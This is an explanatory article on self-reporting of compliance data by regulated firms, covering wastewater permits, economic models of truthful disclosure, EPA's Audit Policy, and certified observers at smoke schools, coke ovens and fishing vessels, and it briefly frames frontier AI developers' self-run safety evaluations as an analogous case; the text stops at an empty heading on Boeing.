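# Self-Reporting of Compliance Data by Regulated Firms: Data Quality, Independence and the Case of AI Safety Evaluations

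## What is compliance self-monitoring, and why do regulators rely on it?

In compliance self-monitoring, a regulated firm takes the measurements that show whether it obeys the rules, using its own staff or contractors it hires. The firm self-reports when it submits those measurements to the regulator or admits violations. Pollution control in the United States depends heavily on both. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) do something similar when they run safety evaluations and report the results themselves. These evaluations test a model for dangerous capabilities or harmful behaviour, or measure how strong its safeguards are. The practice of self-monitoring is much older than AI, and the US wastewater permit shows how it works.

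### The wastewater permit

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory, sewage works or other distinct source needs a permit to discharge wastewater into a river, lake or stream. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees the permit programme, called the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES). EPA has authorized all but three states to run the programme themselves, so for most firms the regulator is a state agency.

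A permit limits the pollutants in a firm's discharge and specifies how the firm must measure them. EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) leaves most of these measurement choices to the official who drafts the permit.

Sampling location comes first, because other water can dilute a pollutant until it seems to be gone. EPA's *Monitoring and Reporting Requirements in NPDES Permits* (2021), a training course for permit writers, gives the example of a metal-finishing plant that treats its cyanide waste by oxidation and then mixes it with other wastewater. A sample from the end of the pipe could pass even if the treatment had failed. The federal standard for that industry therefore requires the plant to meet the cyanide limit after oxidation and before any mixing.

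Federal rules require only enough sampling to give representative data. Permit writers ask for more from a plant with a variable discharge or a poor record, and may ask for less after years of good results. Taking fewer samples makes it more likely that a compliant plant will appear to exceed its limit and that a non-compliant plant will appear to meet it. Suppose the limit on a monthly average is 10 milligrams per litre, a plant's true average is 8, and its daily values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. If the plant takes one sample a month, it has about a 25% chance of exceeding the limit. The average of four independent samples has half the spread (3 divided by the square root of 4), so the chance drops to about 9%. By the same arithmetic, a plant whose true average is 12 would appear to comply about 25% of the time with one sample a month and about 9% of the time with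 four.

The permit writer then picks the type of sample. A grab sample is a single portion collected within 15 minutes, while a composite sample combines portions from a longer period, often a day. Continuous monitoring uses automatic instruments that record without pause. EPA compares the three to a snapshot, a series of snapshots and a surveillance camera. A composite gives a better average for a discharge that varies, but it does not work for substances that change or break down in the bottle, such as residual chlorine. Continuous instruments exist for only a few properties, including flow, temperature and acidity. Where a permit requires continuous monitoring of acidity, the rules allow brief excursions outside the permitted range, up to a total of 7 hours and 26 minutes a month, which is 1% of a 31-day month. An occasional grab sample would miss most such brief excursions.

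The last element is the laboratory method, normally one from EPA's approved list. Approved methods for the same pollutant can differ in sensitivity, and some cannot reliably measure levels as low as some permit limits. A firm using a less sensitive method could then record "not detected" while exceeding its limit, so the permit writer may have to specify the method.

### The discharge monitoring report

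Once it has a permit, the firm samples and analyses its discharge and reports the results of this self-monitoring on a standard form, the discharge monitoring report. Large plants with a continuous discharge usually file monthly, and every permit holder must file at least once a year. The governing regulation, *EPA Administered Permit Programs* (1983) in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), has required electronic filing since December 2016. The regulator compares the reported figures with the limits and, if a figure is too high, can use the firm's own report as the basis of an enforcement case against it.

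Several rules guard against selective reporting. A firm may sample more often than its permit requires, but it must report every result it obtained with an approved method. EPA points out that without this rule, a firm could keep sampling until it got a favourable result and report only that one. The firm must keep its records for at least three years, including who took each sample, exactly where and when, who analysed it and by what technique. A senior officer, or someone that officer has authorized in writing, must sign the report. eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports* requires the signer to certify under penalty of law that the information is, to the best of their knowledge, "true, accurate, and complete". The permit holder remains responsible for reporting even when an outside laboratory did the analysis.

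### Where the data can go wrong

Compliance self-monitoring has five steps: the firm identifies itself as subject to regulation, takes samples, analyses them, reports the results, and submits to checks. *Environmental Enforcement* (1993), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that EPA generally relies on firms to take the first step. A plant that never applies for a permit files no reports, and checking other plants' reports will not reveal it.

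Inspectors may enter the site, copy records and take samples. They can split one of the firm's samples and send half to a government laboratory, or trace a reported number back to the laboratory's worksheets. The strongest check is a backcheck, an unannounced repeat of the measurement by a separate body. Inspections are much less frequent than reports. EPA's *State Compliance Monitoring Expectations* sets a national goal of one inspection every two years for each major facility. At that rate, a plant that reports monthly files about 24 reports between inspections.

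"Data quality" covers four different things here, and a report can pass on one and fail on another.

- Data are complete if nothing is missing. A firm that drops two bad readings and submits a good one fails on this count, however carefully it took the good one.
- They are representative if they reflect normal operation. Sampling only on the best discharge days produces correct numbers about the wrong days.
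- Accuracy is a matter of technique: a technician leaves an unstable sample unrefrigerated, calibrates an instrument badly or misplaces a decimal point.
- Authentic data come from a real measurement that nobody has altered. The trade term for the plainest violation is "dry-labbing", in which a laboratory records results without analysing the sample at all.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better instrument does not stop a manager from choosing the sampling day. A laboratory that receives a bottle from the firm can confirm what was in it, but not how the firm collected or handled the sample.

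How accurate compliance data must be depends on how the regulator will use them. The quality guidance that GAO describes lets a permit writer require estimates to fall within set bounds 99 times out of 100 near a drinking water source, but accept 85 times out of 100 where less is at stake.

### Who holds the sampling bottle

There are four ways to divide the work between firm, regulator and outsiders.

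| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the measurer | In the wastewater case |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator measures | The regulator | A state inspector samples at the outfall |
| The firm's own staff measure | The firm, as employer | A plant operator tests for chlorine on site |
| The firm hires an outside measurer | The firm, as customer | A commercial laboratory analyses the plant's samples |
| Someone other than the firm assigns and pays the measurer | The regulator or another body | A neutral body collects all the data |

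In practice, programmes combine self-monitoring, third-party testing and government inspection. For example, plant staff may collect a sample, a commercial laboratory may analyse it, and a state inspector may repeat both steps once every two years.

The rows differ in independence, meaning how free the measurer is from the measured firm's power over their selection, pay, access, wording and continued employment. A hired laboratory is outside the firm but not independent in this sense, because the firm chose it and can choose another next year. Hiring a laboratory also introduces another party with its own reasons to misreport. GAO notes that commercial laboratories may falsify results to save money or take on more work, sometimes without the client's knowledge. A "third-party auditor", an outside body that measures or checks a firm's compliance, may not be independent either, because the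 firm usually chooses and pays it.

A certified observer has passed an official test of competence in a measurement method. Certification shows that the person can do the job properly, but it does not show who employs them. Using a contractor does not shift responsibility away from the operator. In England, for example, the Environment Agency's *Monitoring discharges to water* allows operators to contract out sampling and analysis but holds them responsible for the quality of the results.

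### Routine readings and confessions

"Self-reporting" can mean either of two things. A firm may routinely submit readings, good or bad, on a schedule that the regulator sets. Or it may discover a violation that nobody had asked it to look for and voluntarily tell the regulator, often hoping for a lighter penalty.

A regulator can see when a monthly report fails to arrive, so a firm that wants to hide a bad month has to bias or falsify what it reports. If the regulator instead relies on firms to confess violations, a firm can hide one by staying silent, because the regulator cannot tell it from a firm with nothing to confess.

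US permits also contain a duty that falls between the two. Under the eCFR text, a permit holder that becomes aware of a violation that may endanger health or the environment must report it orally within 24 hours and, generally, in writing within five days. It must report lesser violations with its next monitoring report. These reports are legally required, but as with a voluntary confession, the regulator often depends on the firm to learn that a violation occurred.

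### Why regulators accept the arrangement

Regulators rely on self-monitoring mainly because they can't afford to collect all the data themselves. EPA tells its permit writers that a regulator with an unlimited budget might do so, or have an impartial third party do it, but that no such budget exists. GAO also attributes EPA's reliance on self-reported data to the high cost of inspections. Other US programmes use self-reporting for thousands of small sites, with gas stations reporting leaks from their underground tanks and hospitals reporting how they dispose of medical waste. It is hard to imagine the government regularly taking samples at all of them.

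GAO gives three further reasons. A firm can measure far more often than an inspector can visit, which in theory gives the regulator a fuller picture. Collecting and reporting figures should draw senior managers' attention to compliance. The reports also help regulators spot problems early and decide where to send their inspectors. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) Electronic Reporting Rule* (2015) cites the same purpose for moving the reports online.

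Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The cost argument holds whether or not firms are honest. GAO presents the point about managers as something that "compliance theory holds" and does not measure the effect. Frequent reporting and targeted inspections are useful only if the data are good, because a firm that falsifies its reports skilfully will appear to need no inspection, and inspectors will go elsewhere.

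Regulators also rely on self-monitoring because some properties, including acidity, chlorine and dissolved oxygen, are so unstable that someone has to analyse them on site, and the people there every day work for the plant.

### The objection

The basic objection to self-monitoring is that the firm supplies the evidence against itself. A high reading can bring penalties and bad publicity. If the cause is a design flaw in the treatment works, the repair may be very expensive, and GAO thought the temptation to falsify might be greatest in such cases. EPA acknowledges to its own permit writers that the permit holder is not impartial, and that the problems that can follow range from badly preserved samples and transcription errors to sampling on the best days and outright falsification.

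That list includes both carelessness and fraud, and the objection applies to both. A manager who sees an alarming number has good reason to check whether the instrument was faulty, but few people look for errors when a number is reassuring. Honest mistakes are therefore more likely to go uncorrected when they favour the firm, so its figures can become biased without anyone lying.

Because nothing can make the firm neutral, the law makes dishonesty risky. Under the eCFR text, anyone who falsifies or tampers with a required monitoring method faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, on a first conviction. Record-keeping rules also make falsification harder, because a person who invents one figure may also have to invent the worksheet, the calibration record and the time of analysis behind it. However, EPA officials told GAO that if a plant holds a sample until the unstable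 compounds break down, and leaves the true sampling time out of the log, routine checks may never catch it and only a witness could prove it. GAO concluded in 1993 that EPA could not ensure the accuracy of the data.

Even so, self-monitoring may well be more useful than the realistic alternative, which for a major plant is an inspection about once every two years and very little in between. Over the same period, monthly self-monitoring produces two dozen reports. The firm has a stake in what they show, but they can still be more informative than a single inspection, provided the firm has some reason to report the months when it didn't comply.

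## When does a firm have reason to report truthfully?

A firm that has exceeded a limit can report the violation and pay for it, or conceal it and hope that nobody finds out. Economists treat this as a comparison of two costs. Let r be the fine for a violation that the firm reports, and q the chance that the regulator finds one that the firm conceals. If the regulator does find it, the firm pays F for the violation and an extra penalty G for the false report. Reporting costs r for certain. Silence costs F + G with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is q(F + G). A firm that cares only about average cost (a "risk-neutral" firm) therefore reports when

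r ≤ q(F + G).

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) derives this condition with a single sanction in place of F + G. Two separate sanctions are a better fit for routine monitoring reports, where a firm conceals a violation by filing a false figure. *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) had already used separate fines for polluting and for under-reporting, in a model based on US law.

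Before deciding what to report, the firm decides whether to comply. A deliberate violation is profitable if it saves the firm more than the lower of the two costs, r and q(F + G).

### A worked example

Suppose a violation saves a firm $50,000, F is $300,000 and r is $60,000. If q is 0.2 and there is no extra penalty for lying, silence costs the firm 0.2 × $300,000 = $60,000 on average. Reporting costs no more than silence, and both cost more than the $50,000 saved, so the firm complies.

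If q drops to 0.1, staying silent about a violation costs the firm only $30,000 on average, so the firm violates, conceals it and comes out $20,000 ahead. A penalty for false reports can change this in two stages.

| q | G | Average cost of silence | Does a deliberate violation pay? | Would the firm report an accidental one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0 | $60,000 | No | Yes |
| 0.1 | $0 | $30,000 | Yes | No |
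| 0.1 | $200,000 | $50,000 | Breaks even | No |
| 0.1 | $250,000 | $55,000 | No | No |
| 0.1 | $300,000 | $60,000 | No | Yes |

When G is above $200,000, the firm no longer gains by breaking the rule on purpose. But if a pump fails and the violation happens anyway, the firm still does better to hide it as long as G is below $300,000. When G is between those two figures, the regulator deters deliberate violations but doesn't get honest reports of accidental ones.

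A discount alone can make a firm report truthfully without making it comply. If the regulator instead cut r to $30,000, the firm would report truthfully but keep violating, because $30,000 is less than the $50,000 it saves.

The discount also has to be large. If G is zero, the condition requires r to be no more than q times F, so the discount must be at least 80% when the chance of discovery is one in five, and at least 90% when it is one in ten. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual discounts were often too small given the odds of punishment.

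For a monthly discharge report, q may be lower still. If an inspector comes once every two years and can detect a false figure only for the current month, the chance of catching any one false report is about 1 in 24. With r at $60,000, F + G would have to reach $1.44 million. An inspector who can trace old figures back to laboratory worksheets has a better chance. So does a regulator that pays for backchecks, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested in India in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2012).

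The law can also raise G without raising fines. The possible prison term for falsifying monitoring data probably deters a manager more than the fine does. Kaplow and Shavell point out that threatening prison for concealment always strengthens a self-reporting scheme. In their basic model the threat also costs society nothing, because every violator confesses and nobody goes to prison.

### What the regulator gains

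Kaplow and Shavell ask whether self-reporting improves on random inspection. They assume that actors are risk-neutral and gain different amounts from a harmful act, and that examinations are always accurate. They also assume that collecting a fine costs nothing and that the largest possible fine is at least as large as the harm. Anyone who confesses pays a fine r and is not examined.

They show that if the regulator sets r equal to the average cost of silence, the same firms violate as before, but enforcement costs less. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms violate, and each firm has a 20% chance of an examination that costs the regulator $5,000. Without self-reporting, the regulator examines 200 firms for $1 million. With it, the 200 violators confess and the regulator examines 20% of the other 800, which is 160 firms, for $800,000. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they exchange an uncertain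 penalty for a known payment.

The saving can disappear if confessions are expensive to process. In the same example, each confession saves an average of $1,000 in examinations, but the regulator must also collect from the 80% of violators it would not otherwise have examined. If each collection costs more than $1,250, the regulator loses money on self-reporting.

Because every violator confesses under this solution, the regulator finds no unreported violations in its 160 examinations. It must still carry them out, since violators confess only because they might be examined. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the regulator will keep examining firms, but a real agency with a tight budget might well cut examinations that never turn anything up.

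When they allow for violations that differ in seriousness, they find that the regulator should most often examine firms that report no violation. The examination rate should fall as the reported violation gets more serious, reaching zero for the most serious. This is hard to reconcile with using self-reports to send inspectors to troubled plants, one of the benefits GAO listed. Visiting a plant that admits a problem may help to fix it, but it does little to keep other firms honest in their reports.

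The economist Arun Malik reached a more cautious conclusion in 1993, using a model described in Heyes's survey of this literature, *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000). In the model, pollution is partly random, so even a careful firm can sometimes pollute too much. The regulator's measurements are noisy, and audits and punishments both cost money. Malik found that with self-reporting the regulator needs to audit firms less often but punish them more often, because every confessed violation leads to a penalty, whereas without self-reporting only detected violations do. Whether society gains depends on the relative cost of audits and sanctions, the accuracy of monitoring and how much pollution control the regulator wants.

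The cost of imposing sanctions matters in practice. Heyes cites a remark by William Reilly, who ran the EPA, that opponents contested four out of five of his decisions in court.

Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added clean-up to the model. A firm that conceals a spill cleans it up only if the regulator catches it, whereas one that reports can start at once. Suppose clean-up costs $30,000 and prevents $100,000 of further damage, and the regulator finds one concealed spill in five. Society then gains $70,000 per spill if firms report, but an average of only $14,000 if they conceal.

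Clean-up also makes reporting more expensive for the firm, so the fine for a reported violation has to be lower. With q at 0.2, F at $300,000, G at zero and clean-up at $30,000, staying silent costs the firm 0.2 × $330,000 = $66,000 on average. The firm will report only if the fine and the clean-up together cost no more than that, so the fine can be at most $36,000, down from $60,000 without clean-up.

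### How a lower fine can raise compliance

Economists wanted to explain why many firms complied with pollution limits even though the expected penalty was tiny. Heyes gives the example of Connecticut, where regulators recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties averaging $221 in only 21 cases.

*Truth or Consequences?* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996), a working paper with a journal version in 1999, proposed an explanation based on self-reporting. In its model, as Heyes summarizes it, a firm's pollution control equipment can stop working, by accident or because someone switched it off. A firm that reports this must get the equipment running again, which it might not otherwise do. Both the violation and the failure to report it are offences, and a heavy fine for the violation encourages firms not to report it.

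Suppose, for illustration, that equipment fails by accident, repair costs $20,000, q is 0.1 and G is $300,000. This time the firm owes the same fine for the violation whether it reports the failure or the regulator discovers it.

- With a fine of $10,000, reporting costs $30,000 including the repair. Silence costs a tenth of $330,000, or $33,000. The firm reports and makes the repair.
- With a fine of $60,000, reporting costs $80,000 and silence a tenth of $380,000, or $38,000. The firm conceals the failure, and nine times out of ten the equipment stays broken.

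Livernois and McKenna conclude that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for noncompliance increase compliance, and that the cheapest way to hold total pollution at a given level is to set that fine at zero. Even with no fine, a firm has to pay for the repair if it reports a violation, and risks the penalty for lying if it doesn't.

The argument depends on the harm continuing until someone repairs it. If a plant empties a tank of solvent into a river in one night, there may be little left to repair, and a zero fine would remove much of the reason not to do it. Oil spills fall in between. Heyes notes that a coastguard may not want very heavy penalties for them, because tanker captains who hope to escape blame would keep quiet and delay the response.

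### What the models leave out

In the models, the firm is one person, but the person who records the reading often isn't the one who pays the fine. A plant manager whose bonus depends on a clean record would lose it by reporting a violation, while much of F and G would fall on the shareholders. The manager may therefore falsify data even when the owners would prefer the truth. A senior officer who then signs the report in good faith certifies false data without lying. Heyes makes the general point that fining shareholders helps only if they can control what their employees do, and that regulators may sometimes do better to punish the employee directly. Owners can apply the same reasoning within the firm. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that employers who treat confessions leniently will need to police their staff less.

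Honest error is a different problem, because a firm can report only what it knows. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that does not know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. No value of G will make the firm report the chemical. A large G may even discourage a firm from looking for violations, since it cannot lie about one it never discovers.

Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose that in the first example (q of 0.2, F of $300,000, no G) they miss a quarter of the violations at firms they examine. The average cost of silence falls from $60,000 to $45,000, and the violation becomes profitable. If they also wrongly find violations at 5% of the compliant firms they examine, compliance costs an average of $3,000 in undeserved fines, which further weakens the incentive to comply. Kaplow and Shavell show that self-reporting saves even more money under these conditions.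 But since all the guilty have already confessed, everyone the regulator punishes for a false report is innocent, which is a serious drawback if G is a prison term.

Some firms own too little to pay the full fine. A fine above a firm's total assets has no more effect than one equal to them, so F + G in the condition can never exceed what the firm owns. In the table, the firm with q at 0.1 and G at $300,000 complies. If it had only $400,000 in assets, silence would cost it at most $40,000 on average, and it would go back to violating and concealing. Heyes also describes how large companies can create this situation deliberately by moving their riskiest activities into a subsidiary that owns very little.

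The same limit matters more when the possible harm is enormous. If an accident would do $10 billion of damage and the firm is worth $1 billion, the firm could pay for only a tenth of the harm even if it were certain to be caught. Kaplow and Shavell's assumption that the maximum fine at least equals the harm does not hold here. They say that their main results survive without it, but the best examination rate may then be 100%, in which case the regulator would lose the savings from checking only occasionally. If the harm is irreversible, an honest report afterwards comes too late to help, so the regulator would need truthful information about the danger beforehand, when there may be no violation to fine.

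The models above also hold q fixed for a given level of enforcement, but firms can spend money to lower it. Heyes describes "sanitized areas", clean parts of a plant that exist only to reduce the odds that an inspector samples the dirty part. Higher fines and more frequent inspections give firms more reason to spend this way, and in his model they can leave the environment worse off. He recommends inspecting less often but more thoroughly.

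Some of the omitted factors favour truthful reporting. Some people report honestly however likely they are to be caught. Heyes notes that statistical estimates of reporting typically predict some truthful reports even with enforcement set to zero, and that parts of the standard theory no longer hold if even a modest share of firms behave this way. Firms also deal with the same regulator for years, so getting caught can mean closer scrutiny long afterwards. This may partly explain why so many complied in Connecticut.

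### Voluntary disclosure under EPA's Audit Policy

Since 1995, EPA has reduced fines for firms that disclose their own violations, under its Audit Policy, revised in 2000. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, explain that an EPA fine has two parts. The "economic benefit" component takes back what the firm gained by delaying or avoiding the cost of compliance, and the "gravity" component punishes the violation. If a firm finds its own violation and meets the policy's conditions, EPA can waive the whole gravity component, but not the economic benefit. The firm must have found the violation through a documented self-audit and must correct it within 60 days (Stafford, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*).

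In the worked example, the economic benefit is the $50,000 that the firm saved, so the other $250,000 of F is gravity. A firm that discloses pays $50,000, while one that stays silent can expect to pay q × $300,000. Disclosure is therefore worthwhile only if q is at least one in six, and the firm with a one-in-ten chance of discovery stays silent. A firm that has filed a form late has saved almost nothing, so it would pay almost nothing to disclose, however unlikely discovery is.

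The disclosures that Pfaff and Sanchirico examined fit this pattern. They typically involved minor violations, and more often concerned reporting than emissions. Firms may not find it worthwhile to disclose serious violations under the policy, or most of their violations may be small. Disclosure records alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The condition also implies that disclosure depends on the threat of discovery. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, tested this by using a comprehensive data set on the Audit Policy to examine how enforcement activity affected the decision to disclose. Their results indicate that regulators have to put substantial resources into enforcement before firms will take part. If so, voluntary disclosure can complement inspection but cannot replace it. However, an earlier analysis found no sign that inspections and enforcement actions increased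 companies' use of the policy.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated disclosure of violations as a sign that a firm was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources away from firms that disclosed. Firms that disclosed therefore received less scrutiny as well as a reduced fine. The reduced scrutiny appeared to be justified, since firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance.

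In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found that abnormal events that released toxic pollution declined on average at facilities that committed to police themselves. When they divided the facilities by compliance history, however, they found strong evidence of a decline at those with clean records and no evidence of one at those with poor records. A regulator that relaxes its scrutiny after every confession would therefore be making a mistake with the firms that most need watching. It would also lower q for those firms, which would weaken their reason to report truthfully the next time.

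Other results are less encouraging. Among 178 chemical industry facilities, those that used the Audit Policy had much the same emissions trends afterwards as those that did not, and formal enforcement action was the best predictor of reductions. These results don't strictly contradict the earlier ones, because one case concerns accidental releases and the other total reported emissions. In all the studies, however, firms chose whether to disclose. A company that volunteers a violation may already have decided to improve, in which case the policy deserves less credit than a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest.

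One proposed remedy for weak incentives is to pay firms to confess, which makes r negative. ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) describes research by Peng Sun of Duke University, who found that the most efficient scheme offers rewards that shrink over the interval between inspections. Kaplow and Shavell had also noted that rewards for truthful reports might improve their scheme, though they thought this contrary to actual practice. A reward would still not reveal a violation that the firm had failed to notice, and disclosure records contain only what firms chose to disclose. Finding out what they missed or withheld requires an outside check, such as researchers' comparison of self-audits with inspections in Norway.

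## Should firms employ certified observers, and what does certification guarantee?

Some compliance data depend on a person's judgement, such as how dense a plume of smoke is, how much unwanted fish a crew has caught, or whether an aircraft design meets the safety rules. In all three cases, US regulators accept findings from officially approved people even when the regulated firm pays them. Approval shows that these people are competent but not that they are independent, which becomes a problem when a bad result would cost their employer money.

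### Smoke school

Opacity is the percentage of light that a plume blocks. Michigan's general limit is 20%. Inspectors originally measured opacity by matching black smoke against a printed chart of grey grids. According to EPA's *Visible Emissions Field Manual* (1993), Los Angeles dropped the chart in the 1950s and 1960s and trained inspectors on a smoke generator instead, and EPA issued its revised national method in 1974.

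EPA's *Method 9* sets the certification test, which candidates take at a "smoke school". A generator produces 25 black plumes and 25 white ones at random opacities, while a meter in its stack measures the true values. The candidate estimates each plume's opacity to the nearest 5%. To pass, they must come within 15 percentage points on every plume, and their average error must not exceed 7.5 points for either colour. Anyone who fails must repeat all 50 readings. The certificate lasts six months, after which the observer must retake the test.

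These tolerances are loose enough that someone who reads every plume 5 points too low will pass. At a stack with a steady opacity of 25%, that person would record 20% and conclude that the plant was meeting a 20% limit.

Retakes make the test even easier to pass. *Quantification of Plume Opacity by Digital Photography* (Du, Rood and colleagues) describes a typical smoke school as six to eight tests over two days. A candidate with a one-in-five chance of passing each test would have an 83% chance of passing at least one of eight, if the results were independent. EPA's *Method 9* (1984), a chapter of its quality assurance handbook, recommends extra training for people who haven't passed after ten tests.

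Smoke schools guard against cheating. EPA's *Self-Audit Guide for Visible Emission Training and Certification Programs* (1993) tells them to supervise the test closely and use a form that candidates can't alter after hearing the answers. But no candidate at a smoke school has an employer who would prefer a low reading.

### How a plant's own employee produces compliance data

In the field, the observer stands with the sun behind them and looks across the plume at its densest point, avoiding any condensed steam. They glance at it every 15 seconds and record the opacity to the nearest 5%. The regulator compares the average of 24 consecutive readings, which cover six minutes, with the limit. If half the readings are 15% and half are 30%, the average is 22.5%, and the plant has exceeded a 20% limit.

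The observer also records the weather, the background, a sketch of where they stood, and their name and affiliation. The affiliation entry is the only part of Method 9 that deals with who employs the observer. A plant can send one of its own workers to smoke school and submit that worker's readings, and many federal and state rules require plants to produce opacity data themselves. The Code of Federal Regulations, for example, requires steel plants to use a certified observer to measure smoke from certain processes during their own performance tests. Another federal rule, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, requires plants to keep each observer's affiliation and field sheets. An inspector can therefore find out later that the observer worked for the plant, but can't check the readings against the original plume.

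EPA measured observer error in field trials that compared 769 sets of 25 plume opacity readings with instrument measurements. For black plumes, every set averaged less than 7.5 percentage points too high, and 99% averaged less than 5 points too high. For white plumes, 99% of sets averaged less than 7.5 points too high, and 95% averaged less than 5 points too high. Later field studies found slightly larger errors.

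All of these figures are for over-reading, which matters most to a plant that fears an unjustified citation. When the plant's own employee takes the readings, under-reading is the greater concern, and the published trial results don't quantify it. EPA acknowledges that under-reading can be significant when the plume and the background look alike, as with grey smoke against an overcast sky. A plant that scheduled its readings for overcast days could get readings that are too low even from a competent and honest observer.

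Method 9 produces no photograph that someone else could use to check the observer's reading. Du and colleagues list this among the method's weaknesses, along with subjectivity and the cost of recertification. In 2003 and 2004, they tested a method based on ordinary digital cameras at a smoke generator, and its errors stayed within the limits that EPA sets for human observers.

### A dispute between observers and an instrument

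At a steel plant in Dearborn, Michigan, visual readings and continuous monitoring gave very different results. The state alleged 67 violations of the opacity limit in the first quarter of 2022, all based on the monitor in the stack. The plant's owner, Cleveland-Cliffs, disputed the allegations in its *Response to Violation Notice dated August 2, 2022* (2022). During the worst month, it had increased its visual observations from 7–9 hours a week to 17–26. Those observations overlapped with 46 alarms in which the monitor showed an average opacity of 20% to 40%, but every visual average was below 6%.

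A gap of at least 14 points is much larger than the average error that smoke school allows. Cleveland-Cliffs argued that the monitor read too high. Three tests of the dust leaving the stack supported that argument, with results averaging less than half the permit limit. But the company had arranged the visual readings itself, and the visual method is known to read low when contrast is poor.

A regulator and a firm can agree on the observations and still disagree about the result. After a test in August 2019, the state calculated a six-minute average of 30%, while the company used the field sheets for the same six minutes and got 26.5%. Michigan allows one six-minute average per hour of up to 27%, so the difference decided whether there had been a violation.

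The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Unopposed Motion to Enter First Material Modification to Consent Decree* (2024) describes how the wider dispute ended. EPA had told the company in 2019 that its proposed repairs to the dust-control equipment would not be enough. The settlement required a penalty of $81,380 and a complete rebuild, which the company finished in March 2023. In the last quarter of 2023, the monitor recorded only seven six-minute exceedances, excluding steam. The low count after the rebuild suggests that the monitor had been responding to real emissions, though it doesn't establish that the earlier readings of 20% to 40% were correct.

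The law sometimes favours human observation over instrument data. EPA's *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997) were meant to let regulators use evidence other than the official test method in enforcement. However, Chapman's *Elements of Enforceable Permit* describes a 2014 case in which a federal court refused to let the government prove violations with data from a continuous monitor. A West Virginia rule required a qualified observer to determine opacity visually, and the court treated that as the only permissible method. Under such a ruling, if inspectors rarely visit, most of the usable evidence may come from observers the plant employs.

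### The regulator's observers at coke ovens

Certified observers don't have to work for the plants they inspect. In the rules for coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, EPA (2023) defines a certified observer as someone employed by the regulator or its designated agent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance tests and procedures*, such an observer must check the ovens for leaks seven days a week. The plant pays for this through a quarterly fee to the enforcement agency but doesn't choose the observer.

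The fee formula allows four hours per inspection for a plant with one battery (a connected row of ovens). At an illustrative rate of $50 an hour, daily inspections would cost about $73,000 a year. A steelmaker can probably afford that, but it would be a large expense for a small workshop with one chimney.

The exception is when no state agency has authority to enforce the rules and EPA enforces them itself. The plant must then hire a certified observer under contract, whom it pays directly.

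### Observers on fishing vessels

The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) certifies observers to work on fishing vessels off Alaska. They record the catch, take biological samples and note bycatch, which is anything the crew catches unintentionally. Managers use these data to track quotas, so an honest count can end a profitable season early.

The observers work for private companies that hold NMFS permits. Until 2013, vessel owners who needed an observer hired and paid one of these companies directly. Owners of vessels in the "full coverage" group, which must carry an observer on every trip, still do.

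The Code of Federal Regulations' *Observer certification and responsibilities* tries to limit the resulting conflicts of interest. Observers in this group may not:

- have a financial interest in a North Pacific fishery, apart from providing observer services
- accept gifts from anyone whose business their work could affect
- serve on a vessel owned or operated by a former employer
- seek work as crew in the fishery while an observer company employs them.

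Observers must also report suspected violations, and NMFS can suspend or revoke their certification if they don't do the job properly. These rules remove most direct ties between observer and vessel, but the observer company still has an interest in keeping the vessel owner as a customer.

A separate problem was that, before 2013, many vessels had to carry an observer only 30% of the time, and their operators chose when. Suppose a vessel makes equal numbers of easy and difficult trips, with 1 tonne of bycatch on each easy trip and 5 tonnes on each difficult one. Its true average is 3 tonnes per trip. If it carries an observer only on easy trips, the data will show an average of 1 tonne, even if the observer counts every fish correctly.

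The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) rule *Groundfish Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska and Pacific Halibut* (2012) set out a new arrangement for vessels that don't need an observer on every trip. From 2013, NMFS hired the observer companies itself and decided where to send their staff. Operators of many of these vessels had to log each planned trip in an online system, where they learned whether NMFS had selected it. Vessels and processors funded the arrangement through a fee of 1.25% of the value of the catch. It also covered halibut vessels and groundfish vessels under 60 feet long, which had not needed observers before, although NMFS left many of the smallest out of the first year's selection.

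One commenter wanted NMFS to assign observers to the full-coverage vessels too. NMFS replied that those vessels could not bias the data by choosing when to carry an observer, because they always carried one. It added that observer companies are not allowed to accept requests for particular observers. But owners can still replace a company whose observers cause them trouble, which the reply does not address.

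The reform cost more than expected. According to the trade publication Fishermen's News, NMFS had estimated that the fee would raise about $4.2 million and pay for 9,027 days of observation at $467 a day. The actual cost was $872 a day, so $4.2 million would pay for only about 4,800 days. The campaign group Oceana reported in *Court Requests Changes to the North Pacific Fisheries Observer Program be Reconsidered* (2014) that coverage fell sharply, including on some of the largest trawlers, and that a federal court told NMFS to reconsider the changes. NMFS's parent agency welcomed the decision because it upheld the programme. Random assignment had made the sample more representative, but the higher daily cost meant fewer observations.

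Assigning observers to fishing trips at random does not stop crews from fishing differently when one is on board, a problem researchers call the observer effect. Chad Demarest, an economist at the US fisheries agency, compared successive trips by the same groundfish vessels in New England and found that they tended to make shorter trips and land less fish with an observer aboard. Even accurate data from randomly chosen trips can therefore misrepresent the unobserved ones. Putting an observer on every trip solves this problem, and using video to check fishing logbooks may be a cheaper substitute.

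### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

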